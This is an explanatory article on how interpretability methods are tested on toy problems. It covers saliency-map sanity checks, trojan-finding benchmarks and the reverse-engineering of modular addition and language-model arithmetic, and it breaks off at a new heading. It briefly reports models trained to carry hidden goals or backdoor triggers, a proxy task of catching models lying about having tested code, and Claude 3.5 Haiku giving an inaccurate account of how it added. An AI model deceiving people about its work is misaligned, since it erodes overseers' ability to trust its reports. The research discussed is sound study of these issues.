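# Toy problems as tests of interpretability methods, and how far their results carry over

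## What a toy demonstration can and cannot show

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. A network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process adjusts until the network does its task well. Researchers don't write the rules that the network ends up following and can't simply read them off the weights. They build methods for recovering some of those rules, such as which parts of an image mattered to a classifier, or whether a language model keeps an internal record that a statement is false. They often test these methods on a toy problem, a small or artificial task that is easy to control and whose correct answer, the ground truth, they already know or can check. Researchers rarely have a ground truth for real models. A method's success on a toy problem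 may not carry over to the larger and messier settings where people want to use it.

### Illusory and unimportant insights

In the 2025 essay *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability progress*, Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks described two ways an interpretability result can disappoint. The insight may be a by-product of the method that looks like a fact about the network, or it may be true but unimportant.

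Marks's favourite illusion is the saliency map, a picture that highlights the parts of an image that supposedly drove a classifier's answer. The maps looked just as compelling when researchers applied the technique to an untrained network with random weights. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) draw a warning from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Because the standard analyses of the time were statistically flawed, they reported brain regions that predicted social emotions. Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has many false findings of this kind, and that even causal analyses, in which researchers alter something inside the network and watch what changes, can produce them. This is a problem because many researchers would use an intervention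 to confirm a doubtful finding.

Controls such as the random network catch some of these errors, but researchers usually devise a control after a new kind of claim has appeared and somebody has begun to doubt it. The newest claims therefore have the least protection against such errors.

As an example of an unimportant insight, Marks imagines a researcher discovering that, because of a rare numerical fault, GPT-2 (an early language model from OpenAI) represents the phrase "tough luck" by a list of numbers 1.00001 times larger than it should be. The discovery would be true but useless. A more serious worry is that real insights may still fall far short of the goal. Some neuroscientists have long hoped that their field would yield a truth serum, but as far as Marks knows, nothing it has produced works better than alcohol. (Marks claims no knowledge of neuroscience and is happy for readers to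 treat this as a fable.) From the outside, it is hard to tell whether such a field is a few discoveries away from beating alcohol or hopelessly far behind it.

### Downstream tasks and baselines

Marks proposes using the insight for a downstream task, meaning one whose goal can be stated without mentioning interpretability, such as making a model more honest. Finding a circuit, the group of internal components that together produce some behaviour, does not count. Only interpretability methods can find circuits, so no outside method can compete, and the people judging whether the circuit is right have to rely on the ideas being tested. Marks likens this to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, justifying the theory to the head of AT&T by its applications within information theory. Barez, Haklay and colleagues make a similar case in a position paper on what they call actionability,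 arguing that interpretability should be judged by the concrete decisions and interventions it makes possible outside interpretability research.

Marks claims that if an insight lets someone solve a downstream task that no other method can solve, even a toy one, this is evidence that the insight is neither illusory nor a curiosity. An illusory insight should fail when someone tries to use it, and one that solves a task is at least less likely to be a curiosity like the one about "tough luck".

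Success on a toy task is better evidence that an insight is true than that it is important, because the task may be one that nobody needs to solve. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 statement of research strategy from the company's interpretability team, notes in a footnote that downstream tasks are good at producing true insights, but that these need not be important.

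The words "no other method" also matter, because they call for comparison with baselines, the simpler or rival methods that researchers try on the same task. If the task is to make a model more honest, the obvious baselines are to instruct it to be honest, to put a few examples of honest answers in its prompt, and to train it further on such examples (fine-tuning). Marks insists on comparison with the best existing baseline, which the inventors of the new method may never have thought of. Marks learned this from experience. Marks and colleagues had built a method to remove gender cues from a classifier of biographies, and *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* pointed out that deleting gendered words was a crude competitor.

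Marks separates whether a method works as intended from whether it outperforms the alternatives. An unexpectedly strong baseline refutes the claim that the method was needed, but doesn't undermine the evidence that the method works as intended. It also raises the suspicion that the method succeeded only by doing the same thing as the baseline, in which case it will fail wherever the baseline fails. Marks thinks that only tests on further tasks can settle this. A wider lesson is that tasks on which interpretability beats everything else are rarer than its practitioners had supposed.

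In a follow-up essay, *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Marks explains why they should be rare. Ordinary machine learning is very good at using examples and feedback on a model's outputs to produce a model that behaves accordingly. If people can easily provoke and recognise a fault, they can usually train it away, and an interpretability method is unlikely to do better. Such a method has the best chance of helping when ordinary training is hard to apply, either because the right data are unavailable or because nobody can tell a good output from a bad one.

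### Fair fight, no holds barred, in the wild

Marks sorts demonstrations into three grades. An invented example shows how they differ. A city housing office wants a language model to sort tenants' letters into urgent and routine repairs. It has 2,000 labelled letters, but all the urgent ones happen to date from winter and all the routine ones from summer. A sorter trained on them can score perfectly on these letters by recognising winter, and will then miss a burst pipe in July. The task is to build a sorter that works all year round. The researchers keep a separate set of letters from every season for testing, which no method may train on.

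In a *fair fight*, all methods work under the same stated restrictions on data and access. Here, each method can use only the 2,000 letters and the model, including its internals. The interpretability method searches the model for internal features that respond to the season and switches them off. A second method is to tell the model to ignore the time of year. A third is to remove every wintry word from the letters before training, which loses the frozen pipes along with the frost. If the interpretability method does best on the July letters, there is less reason to suspect that its findings are an illusion. Switching off components at random would hardly have helped, so its builders have decent grounds for thinking that those features really did carry information about the season.

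A *no holds barred* contest lifts the restrictions on competing methods. Someone at the office could spend an afternoon labelling letters from last July, or have another language model write a few hundred summer emergencies, and train on those. If an interpretability method still wins, its earlier win did not depend on the restrictions. This is a much harder test, and Marks says outright that the biography method would fail it against anyone free to generate extra data.

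A problem *in the wild* is a naturally occurring one, which nobody planted for study. Suppose the office's sorter has been running for a year, tenants complain about leaks that no one came to mend, and the staff cannot work out why. If an interpretability method helps them find and repair the fault where their other methods have failed, that also removes the suspicion that researchers picked or built a problem to suit the tool.

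Marks asks interpretability researchers only for fair fights, arguing that these capture most of a demonstration's value as a check on insights. The harder grades also raise the question of whether the problems a method can solve are ones people will actually face. That is ultimately an empirical question, but Marks thinks arguments about what future systems will be like can partly substitute for evidence. Marks also holds that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough and partial understanding should be useful already, so there is no reason to wait for a complete account of a network before asking for a demonstration.

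The weak point of a fair fight is the choice of restrictions, because almost any method can win if the designer forbids its rivals enough. The restrictions should therefore resemble an obstacle that exists outside the experiment. *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* gives an example from medicine. A hospital group trains a classifier to spot pneumonia on chest X-rays, but all the X-rays with pneumonia come from hospital A and all those without it come from hospital B, so the classifier learns to tell the hospitals apart. Collecting better data might mean moving sick patients between hospitals, which makes a ban on new data realistic. The same ban is unrealistic for the housing office, which could fix its problem with an afternoon of labelling, so a win there would be better evidence that the method works than that anybody needs it.

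### Three things called toy

Researchers use the word "toy" for at least three kinds of experiment, and each can mislead in its own way.

In its oldest use, "toy" describes a network small enough that a person can hope to work out everything it does. The obvious risk is that results won't carry over to larger models. A method that requires weeks of human attention to a few thousand weights may have no equivalent for a model with billions, and the small network may have a more orderly internal structure than a large one.

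A researcher can also give an artificial task to a real model, as with the tenants' letters. The network then has all the complexity of one that people actually use, but the task may be too easy. If a shortcut such as deleting a few words can solve it, a method may look good by finding that shortcut.

Researchers also deliberately train real models to have an unwanted or unusual trait, such as a hidden goal, so that they can study it. Such a model is called a model organism, a term biologists use for a species, like the fruit fly, that stands in for others. The researchers know exactly what there is to find, which they almost never do with a fault that arose by itself. But their training may leave traces that a naturally occurring fault would lack, and a method may pick up those traces. Google DeepMind holds work on tiny models and model organisms to a higher standard of justification because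 it worries about studying quirks that will not generalise. Researchers disagree about how far to distrust such settings.

### The tools

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers for every token, often thousands of numbers long. These numbers are called activations and, unlike the model's weights, they change with the input. A list of *n* numbers defines a point in *n*-dimensional space, and much interpretability research rests on the hope that properties people care about, such as whether a sentence is true, correspond to directions in that space.

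A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off a model's activations. To build one for falsehood, they run the model on many statements labelled true or false and record the activations *a* for each. They then fit a list of numbers *w* and an offset *b* so that *w·a + b* is positive for the false statements and negative for the true ones. The sign of this sum is then used to classify new statements. A probe that works shows that the activations contain information about falsehood, or about something that accompanied falsehood in the examples. It does not show that the model uses that information, and Méloux and colleagues count probing among the methods that can yield plausible artefacts. It is also unclear whether a probe is an interpretability method at all. Marks counts it as an outside baseline when researchers use it only as a classifier and never examine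 the direction *w*.

Researchers use a steering vector to change a model's activations instead of reading them. In the simplest method, they run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as an instruction to be cheerful and one to be gloomy, and subtract the second set of activations from the first. The difference *v* is the steering vector. While the model writes, they replace its activations *a* at some layer with *a + cv*, where the number *c* sets the strength. A positive *c* should make the text more cheerful and a negative one gloomier. If the prompts also differ in a way the researchers overlooked, the vector will include that difference too, and it may be what changes the model's behaviour.

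A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They hope each feature will stand for something a person can recognise.

Finally, a proxy task is a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a goal nobody can test yet. Google DeepMind pairs each proxy task with a "North Star", the real goal behind it. If the North Star is to detect deception in future AI systems, the proxy might be to catch present models lying about whether they tested their code. The team regards proxy tasks as very close to Marks's downstream tasks and adds the North Star to address the worry about importance. It judges a proxy by whether success would change a researcher's mind about progress towards the goal. Proxies can become misleading when people optimise for them too hard. A lie detector that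 responds only to open admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now" in its reasoning, could get a perfect score on a benchmark made of such cases and miss every lie a model planned more carefully.

For any toy result, we need to know whether the method found something real in the network and whether its success there predicted that it would be useful elsewhere.

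## Saliency maps tested on random networks and planted triggers

An image classifier takes a photograph's pixel values and computes a score for each possible class, such as "goose" or "fire engine". It outputs the class with the highest score. Saliency maps are meant to mark the pixels that mattered most to that score, and people use them to check, for example, whether the output "goose" depends on the bird or on the sky behind it.

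The simplest kind of map is the gradient. If *S*(*x*) is the score that the network gives to one class for the image *x*, the map gives each pixel *i* the value ∂*S*/∂*xᵢ*, the rate at which the score changes as that pixel alone gets brighter. Suppose a classifier took images of only two pixels and computed its score as 3*x₁* − 0.5*x₂*. Brightening the first pixel by 0.01 would raise the score by 0.03, and brightening the second by the same amount would lower it by 0.005. The map would be (3, −0.5), and ignoring the signs, one would call the first pixel six times as important. Deep networks have no such simple formula, but backpropagation, which training already uses to work out how each weight affects the error, also gives the derivative for every pixel.

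A large derivative means only that the score is sensitive to small changes in that pixel. People usually take the map to show what the network has learned to rely on, which is a stronger claim. Gradient maps are also speckled and hard to read, so researchers invented versions that look better. With real photographs, they had no ground truth for checking whether these versions were more accurate.

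### Scrambling the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests whether a saliency map depends on what a network has learned. If it does, destroying what the network has learned should change the map.

The weight-randomisation test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, working back from the output to the input, and compared the saliency map at each stage with the original. A second version randomised a single layer and left the rest unchanged. The test used Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet photographs and randomised in 17 stages, as well as smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

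In the label-randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. If a method produces much the same map for this network as for a properly trained one, the map can't be explaining how images relate to their labels. They give the example of CT scans, where an explanation that stays the same when the diagnoses are assigned at random doesn't explain the link between scan and diagnosis.

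| Method | How it makes a map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Takes the derivative of the score for each pixel | Passed |
| GradCAM | Weights the outputs of the last convolutional layer by their gradients, giving a coarse map | Passed |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies the gradient by the image | Mixed |
| Integrated Gradients | Adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies by the difference | Mixed |
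| Guided Backpropagation | Discards negative values on the way back through the layers | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies GradCAM by Guided Backpropagation | Failed |

Marks's remark that the maps looked just as compelling on an untrained network is therefore true of only some methods. Guided Backpropagation gave almost the same map of a bird however much of Inception the researchers had scrambled. With Integrated Gradients, the bird's outline survived several stages of scrambling, but the pattern of positive and negative values was lost almost at once. A map showing only the size of each value would have hidden that change. One reason the outline survives is that Integrated Gradients multiplies the gradients by the image itself. When Adebayo and colleagues replaced the gradient with random numbers, the structure of the image still dominated the result, especially for digits on an empty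 background.

They also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no network or training at all. The results looked strikingly like Guided Backpropagation. A very small network shows how this can happen. It slides a 3×3 grid of weights *w* over the image, takes a weighted sum at each position, sets negative sums to zero and adds up the rest. The derivative of its score for the pixel in row *i* and column *j* is

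Σₖ Σₘ *a*(*i*+*k*, *j*+*m*) · *w*(*k*, *m*), with *k* and *m* each running from −1 to 1,

where *a* is 1 at positions whose sum was positive and 0 elsewhere. In an even patch of sky, the pattern of ones and zeros is the same around every pixel, so every pixel gets the same value. Along the outline of a bird the pattern changes and so does the value. The outline can therefore show up even when the weights are random.

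Looking at more photographs would not have exposed the problem, because people expect a good explanation to highlight a bird's outline, and an edge detector highlights it too. A random network helps tell these cases apart. It has learned nothing about birds, so whatever appears in its map must come from the image, the method or the network's architecture. Researchers later ran a similar test on sparse autoencoders.

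### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images had biased the result. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a correct map should highlight it, and a random network's map may well do the same even if the method is perfect. They therefore built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, they combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one belonging to a particular group of classes. In their examples, Guided Backpropagation highlighted both objects for a random network and only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed on this task after failing in 2018.

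Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised two more problems. First, the usual measure of similarity between maps depends on how their pixels vary together, so a method that outputs pure noise gets an excellent score. Gradient maps resemble noise, which may have helped them to pass. Second, scrambling from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no choice of weights above them can make the lake affect the network's answer, so an accurate map should leave it dark both before and after scrambling. They also found that Guided Backpropagation did better than the gradient at picking out regions whose removal changed the network's answer.

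The point about lower layers is less convincing at the end of the 2018 test, when every layer was random and Guided Backpropagation's maps had still hardly changed. Binder and colleagues don't dispute that a good method should be sensitive to a network's weights, but they object to choosing or discarding a method based on this test alone. Recent papers use the test more cautiously. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as one measure among many. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that the maps of a method called SplitLRP barely changed when the top three layers were random, but cites Binder and colleagues and treats the test as a diagnostic to use alongside others.

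If a saliency method produces the same map of a photograph for a trained network and a random one, that map is not evidence of what the trained network learned, though the method may do better on another task. We learn even less from a pass, because random noise can also pass. A pass only justifies trying the method on a harder test, such as finding a fault that researchers have planted.

### Skies, bamboo and hospital tags

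For *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues pasted every bird in a training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a classifier to tell birds from dogs. It sorted empty skies from empty bamboo forests with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds. The researchers tested 15 saliency methods on the classifier and concluded that the methods pointed to the background. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the maps scored 0.78 to 0.98 against a reference map. That reference made high scores easier to get, because the researchers had built it partly from maps of the background alone. Against a simpler reference that assigned all importance to the background, most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.1.

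The maps helped less with another planted fault. The researchers gave a tenth of the training images the wrong label. The map for a mislabelled image looked much like the map for the same image correctly labelled, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99.

They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. Each tester used one of three kinds of map and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they were to recommend each classifier. For the three kinds of map, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a classifier without faults and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on backgrounds. Most testers noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong place, yet some still recommended the classifier that relied on backgrounds. They rejected classifiers with other faults more firmly, but mainly because the predictions were visibly wrong.

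The researchers already knew that the background was to blame, but a hospital engineer checking a new classifier would not know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained one classifier to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, after stamping a hospital tag on all the training images from children before puberty. Other classifiers learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a classifier as reliant on a cue if adding the cue to images the classifier had placed in other classes moved more than 85% of them into the class associated with the cue.

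When the tag was in the image, the four saliency methods tested highlighted it. For a classifier that relied on the tag, their maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag, but the maps for a classifier that ignored the tag still scored 0.46 to 0.61. In the dog-breed version of the experiment, the gap almost disappeared, with scores of 0.71 to 0.88 for the classifier that relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 for the one that ignored it. A highlighted tag was therefore weak evidence that the classifier was using it.

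When the image had no tag, there was nothing to highlight. Three of the four methods did give rather different maps of these images for the reliant and normal classifiers, but that wouldn't help an engineer who has no normal classifier for comparison. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) gives a recent example of the same problem. A classifier trained on images with a planted red patch mistook a sheep for a cow, and GradCAM could not show why because the test image contained no patch. The researchers found the patch by tracing the mistake back to the training images that had most influenced it.

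Adebayo and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They warned some participants about possible spurious cues but not others. No explanation method led unwarned participants to reject the faulty classifiers conclusively. Among warned participants, only those using TCAV did so, giving a median rating of 2 out of 5. TCAV measures how much a classifier depends on a concept that the user names in advance, so it works only for someone who already has a suspicion. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a different way to score explanations and argues that some may be effective for detecting unknown cues.

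### Trojans

A trojan is a hidden trigger that someone deliberately trains into a network so that an input containing it produces a particular wrong answer. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in an ImageNet classifier. Four were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the classifier answer "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as jaguar print over the whole image. The other four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which made the classifier answer "cicada" when it appeared in a photograph. The patches and styles worked on 82% to 100% of test images, but the objects worked on only 31% to 43%.

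Casper and colleagues first tested 16 saliency methods on an easy version of the task, using images that already contained a patch and measuring how well each map matched the patch's position. Only Occlusion, which covers part of the image and records how the score changes, consistently beat an edge detector. Five others, including the plain gradient that had passed in 2018, did modestly better than the edge detector on average.

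They then tested nine methods that don't need an image containing the trigger. These methods generate or assemble pictures that push the classifier towards a chosen answer, and the pictures are meant to resemble the trigger. A thousand people used the pictures to try to pick the true trigger from eight options, where chance was 12.5%. No single method helped people choose correctly more than half the time, and none was generally successful when the trigger was a visual style. Showing people the pictures from all nine methods together gave the best result, though not by a statistically significant margin.

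Casper and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how much a poor score here should count against a method, because they tested only 12 trojans and used multiple-choice questions. They also note that planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and answer, so real faults may be harder to find. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), a report on a contest built on the same benchmark, calls trojan-finding "a basic sanity check" and notes that not all real bugs are likely to resemble trojans. Researchers have since used the same basic design on language models, planting behaviours and then searching for them.

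One of the nine methods, SNAFUE, also found faults that nobody had planted. It searches a large bank of natural images for patches that cause a chosen mistake when pasted into a photograph. Casper and colleagues found that adding a young child to a picture of a tandem bicycle could make a classifier label it "tricycle". Such searches worked much better between similar classes. When the researchers tried to make the classifier mistake clothing for vehicles and other traffic objects, only one of 1,000 natural patches succeeded on at least half the photographs.

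### What recent studies conclude

Marks relays one report in favour of saliency maps. After a talk on the subject, Martin Wattenberg, a professor, told Marks about researchers who had used the maps to notice that some of their images had the labels written inside them. Marks has not looked into the case, but the planted tests give some hope that saliency maps can reveal this kind of fault, where the cue is visible in the image the user is inspecting.

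One of the best-known successes of these methods is a similar discovery from 2019. Researchers using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes shares of the score back through the layers to the pixels, found that a classifier of horses and cars relied on a photographer's watermark. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, recreated this situation with 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They trained some classifiers on data in which 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carried a watermark, others on data in which half of each did, and others on pictures without watermarks. The first group clearly used the watermark, because their performance (where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer helped distinguish dogs from cats.

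All five methods that Clark and colleagues tested, including LRP with its 2019 settings, highlighted the watermark for every group, even for classifiers trained without one. The presence of a watermark in the image explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the maps gave to that area, while whether it had been informative in training explained at most 3%. The maps again resembled the output of an edge detector. The 2019 researchers may still have been right about their classifier, but on this evidence the highlighted watermark doesn't establish it. Similarly, in Wattenberg's example, a method that highlights any crisp lettering could help someone notice labels in the data without showing that the network uses them. However, Clark and colleagues discarded the signs of the pixel values, which had carried information in the 2018 tests.

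All five of those methods send values backwards through the network. Methods that alter the image and run the network again have a better record, as with Occlusion in the trojan tests. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, got a similar result with a classifier that detects AI-generated photographs in online shop reviews. They deleted the region each map highlighted and checked whether the score changed more than it did with a random map. Of 17 maps, 12 beat the random one on photographs with AI edits and eight on fully generated ones. Methods that alter the image did best. No variant of GradCAM, which had passed both tests in 2018, showed any advantage.

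With an earlier detector that called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, none of the maps beat a random one. A ranking of methods on one network may therefore not hold for another, even one that does the same job. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that every such method rests on assumptions, such as what counts as the absence of a feature, and that researchers should report these along with the map. Kuturin and colleagues call their own deletion test "necessary and not sufficient". They did not test whether the maps help a moderator decide if a photograph is fake.

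## Reverse-engineering networks trained on small algorithmic tasks

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want to know the calculation a network performs in enough detail to write it out as a program. A saliency map, even an accurate one, shows only which parts of an input affected the network's answer. Researchers have come closest to their goal with small networks trained on arithmetic, where they can check every answer.

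The best-known task is modular addition, which works like the hours on a clock. To add two numbers modulo *P*, one adds them and keeps the remainder after dividing by *P*, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind language models) to do this for *P* = 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and keeping the rest for testing. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others, as if it had memorised a table. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the unseen pairs right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking". To do this, the network must have found a general method, which Nanda and colleagues worked out.

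### Adding by rotation

The network represents each number as a point on a circle. For a whole number *k*, called a frequency, let *w* = 2π*k*/*P*. The number *a* becomes the point at angle *wa*, with coordinates cos *wa* and sin *wa*. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and the remainder takes care of itself, because *P* steps lead back to the start. The network has only the sines and cosines to work with, but two identities from school trigonometry are enough:

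cos *w*(*a*+*b*) = cos *wa* · cos *wb* − sin *wa* · sin *wb*

sin *w*(*a*+*b*) = sin *wa* · cos *wb* + cos *wa* · sin *wb*

The network then gives every candidate answer *c* the score

cos *w*(*a*+*b*−*c*) = cos *w*(*a*+*b*) · cos *wc* + sin *w*(*a*+*b*) · sin *wc*.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, which happens only if *c* is the right answer.

Suppose *P* = 5 and the sum is 3 + 4, which should give 2. With *k* = 1, each step is 72°. The number 3 lies at 216°, with coordinates (−0.809, −0.588), and 4 lies at 288°, with coordinates (0.309, −0.951). The first identity gives (−0.809)(0.309) − (−0.588)(−0.951) = −0.809, and the second gives 0.588. These are the coordinates of the point at 144°, which is where 2 lies. The scores at this frequency and at *k* = 2 are:

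| Candidate answer | Score at *k* = 1 | Score at *k* = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to pick the right answer here, but the second widens its lead over the wrong answers. With *P* = 113 the extra frequencies matter much more, because at any single frequency the best wrong answers score 0.998. Each frequency puts the numbers in a different order around the circle, so a wrong answer that comes close at one frequency usually does badly at another. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

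### Testing the explanation

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by ablation, which means removing part of a network's computation and measuring the effect, in this case on the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output raised the loss sharply, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Removing everything except the five frequencies cut the loss by 70%. They also identified ten directions in the activations, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Without these, the network did worse than if it had given all 113 answers equal probability.

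In another test, they replaced 433 of the network's 512 neurons with simple formulas made of sines and cosines at a single frequency. Accuracy didn't change, and the loss rose by only 3%. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary ablation, which makes almost any network worse whether or not the theory behind it is right. A network is unlikely to keep working when formulas from a wrong theory replace most of its neurons.

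This account also helped explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked how well the network performed using only the five frequencies, and how badly it performed on its training pairs without them. The rotation method developed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while the network's performance on unseen pairs hardly changed. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, then removed the memorised answers, and performance on unseen pairs jumped. The jump was therefore the end of a gradual process that test scores had not revealed. Nanda and colleagues warn that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures apply only to small networks on this task.

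### A second algorithm for the same task

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) called the rotation method the Clock and showed that other networks learn modular addition differently. A transformer's attention layers move information between tokens. When the researchers fixed the attention so that it treated all tokens alike, their network learned a method they called the Pizza.

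A Pizza network averages the two points, which gives the point halfway between them. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. The network therefore needs to work out which line the midpoint is nearest to, and the regions around the lines look like slices of pizza. MLP layers can do this easily because it requires only absolute values, whereas the Clock has to multiply numbers that depend on the two inputs. The Pizza's score for a candidate *c* is

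|cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| · cos *w*(*a*+*b*−*c*),

which is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the two numbers are. Modulo 5, the sums 1 + 1, 3 + 4 and 0 + 2 all equal 2. At *k* = 1, a Clock gives the answer 2 a score of 1 in each case, but a Pizza gives it 1, 0.81 and 0.31. The points for 0 and 2 lie far apart, so their midpoint is close to the centre, where the slices are narrow and a small error can lead to the wrong one.

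Researchers can use this difference to tell the methods apart. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained more than 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the Clock formula about 75%. As they gradually restored normal attention, networks switched rather abruptly from Pizza to Clock. Many networks seemed to use neither. By their criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained arranged the numbers in circles, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers.

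Knowing that a network performs a given task perfectly therefore isn't enough to tell which algorithm it has learned. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the differences between networks are more superficial than they seem, because the networks all carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a way of recovering a number from its remainders. If so, an abstract description of one network might apply to others even when a detailed one would not.

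### Addition in large language models

Language models learn to add as a by-product of predicting text, and ordinary sums don't wrap around like hours on a clock. Still, some of the Fourier analysis (the description of activations as combinations of waves) did generalise to other problems, though Nanda had guessed that none of it would.

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, on sums of numbers up to 260 until it got 99.7% right. They then broke down its scores for the possible answers into waves. A wave with period 2 separates even answers from odd ones, and one with period 10 favours a particular last digit. Longer waves give the rough size of the answer.

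Removing the long waves from the output of the MLP layers reduced accuracy to 36%. The model typically missed by 10, 50 or 100 but got the last digit right. Removing the short waves from the attention layers reduced accuracy to 78%, with errors smaller than 6. In both cases the type of error fits the theory, which is more convincing than a drop in accuracy alone.

Zhou and colleagues also trained the same network from scratch on the same sums. It reached only 94% accuracy and showed no short waves, and its wrong answers were often off by one. A smaller version of GPT-2 reached 54% from scratch but 100% when they started it with number representations from a model already trained on ordinary text. Here, a network trained only on sums would have been a misleading toy version of a language model doing addition. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), whether the waves appear in such a network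 depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the Clock in three models with six to eight billion parameters. They found that the models represent a number as a point on a "generalised helix", which combines a line with four circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. To test whether the models use this helix, they gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activations with those their formula predicted for the right number. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.2. Inserting the real activations for the right number raised it by 8.3, and using a standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.1.

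Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the sum through GPT-J. Attention layers bring the two helices together at the last token, MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. How layers 14 to 18 build that helix is unknown. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect the layers use the trigonometric identities, but they could not isolate that computation and note that Nanda and colleagues had not either. The evidence for a helix of the sum was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

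### One algorithm or many rules of thumb

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already studied two of the same models, along with two versions of Llama 3, and reached a different conclusion. They found that about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough for Llama 3 8B to do arithmetic correctly. Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One activated for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of answers in that range. For 226 − 68, this neuron and many others each added a little to the score of 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

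They sorted 91% of the important neurons into such types. When they switched off all neurons of one type, accuracy on the sums that type should affect fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other sums fell less. They defined the types by patterns that people can recognise, and they admit that these may not be the patterns that matter most in the model.

The two accounts are more compatible than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows a rule of thumb and also forms part of a wave with period 2. Nikankin and colleagues accept Fourier features as one part of a more complex mechanism, while Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the Clock may be one method among several. They disagree about whether to call the whole mechanism an algorithm. The distinction matters in practice because people would expect a true algorithm to work on every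 sum, whereas a collection of partial rules can fail where the rules are weak. Nikankin and colleagues found that when Llama 3 8B made mistakes, it had enough relevant neurons, but their combined support for the right answer was slightly too weak.

Anthropic's 2025 study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku found a division of labour like the one in GPT-2-XL. To add 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the size of the answer while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the 1.

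### Months, weekdays and hours

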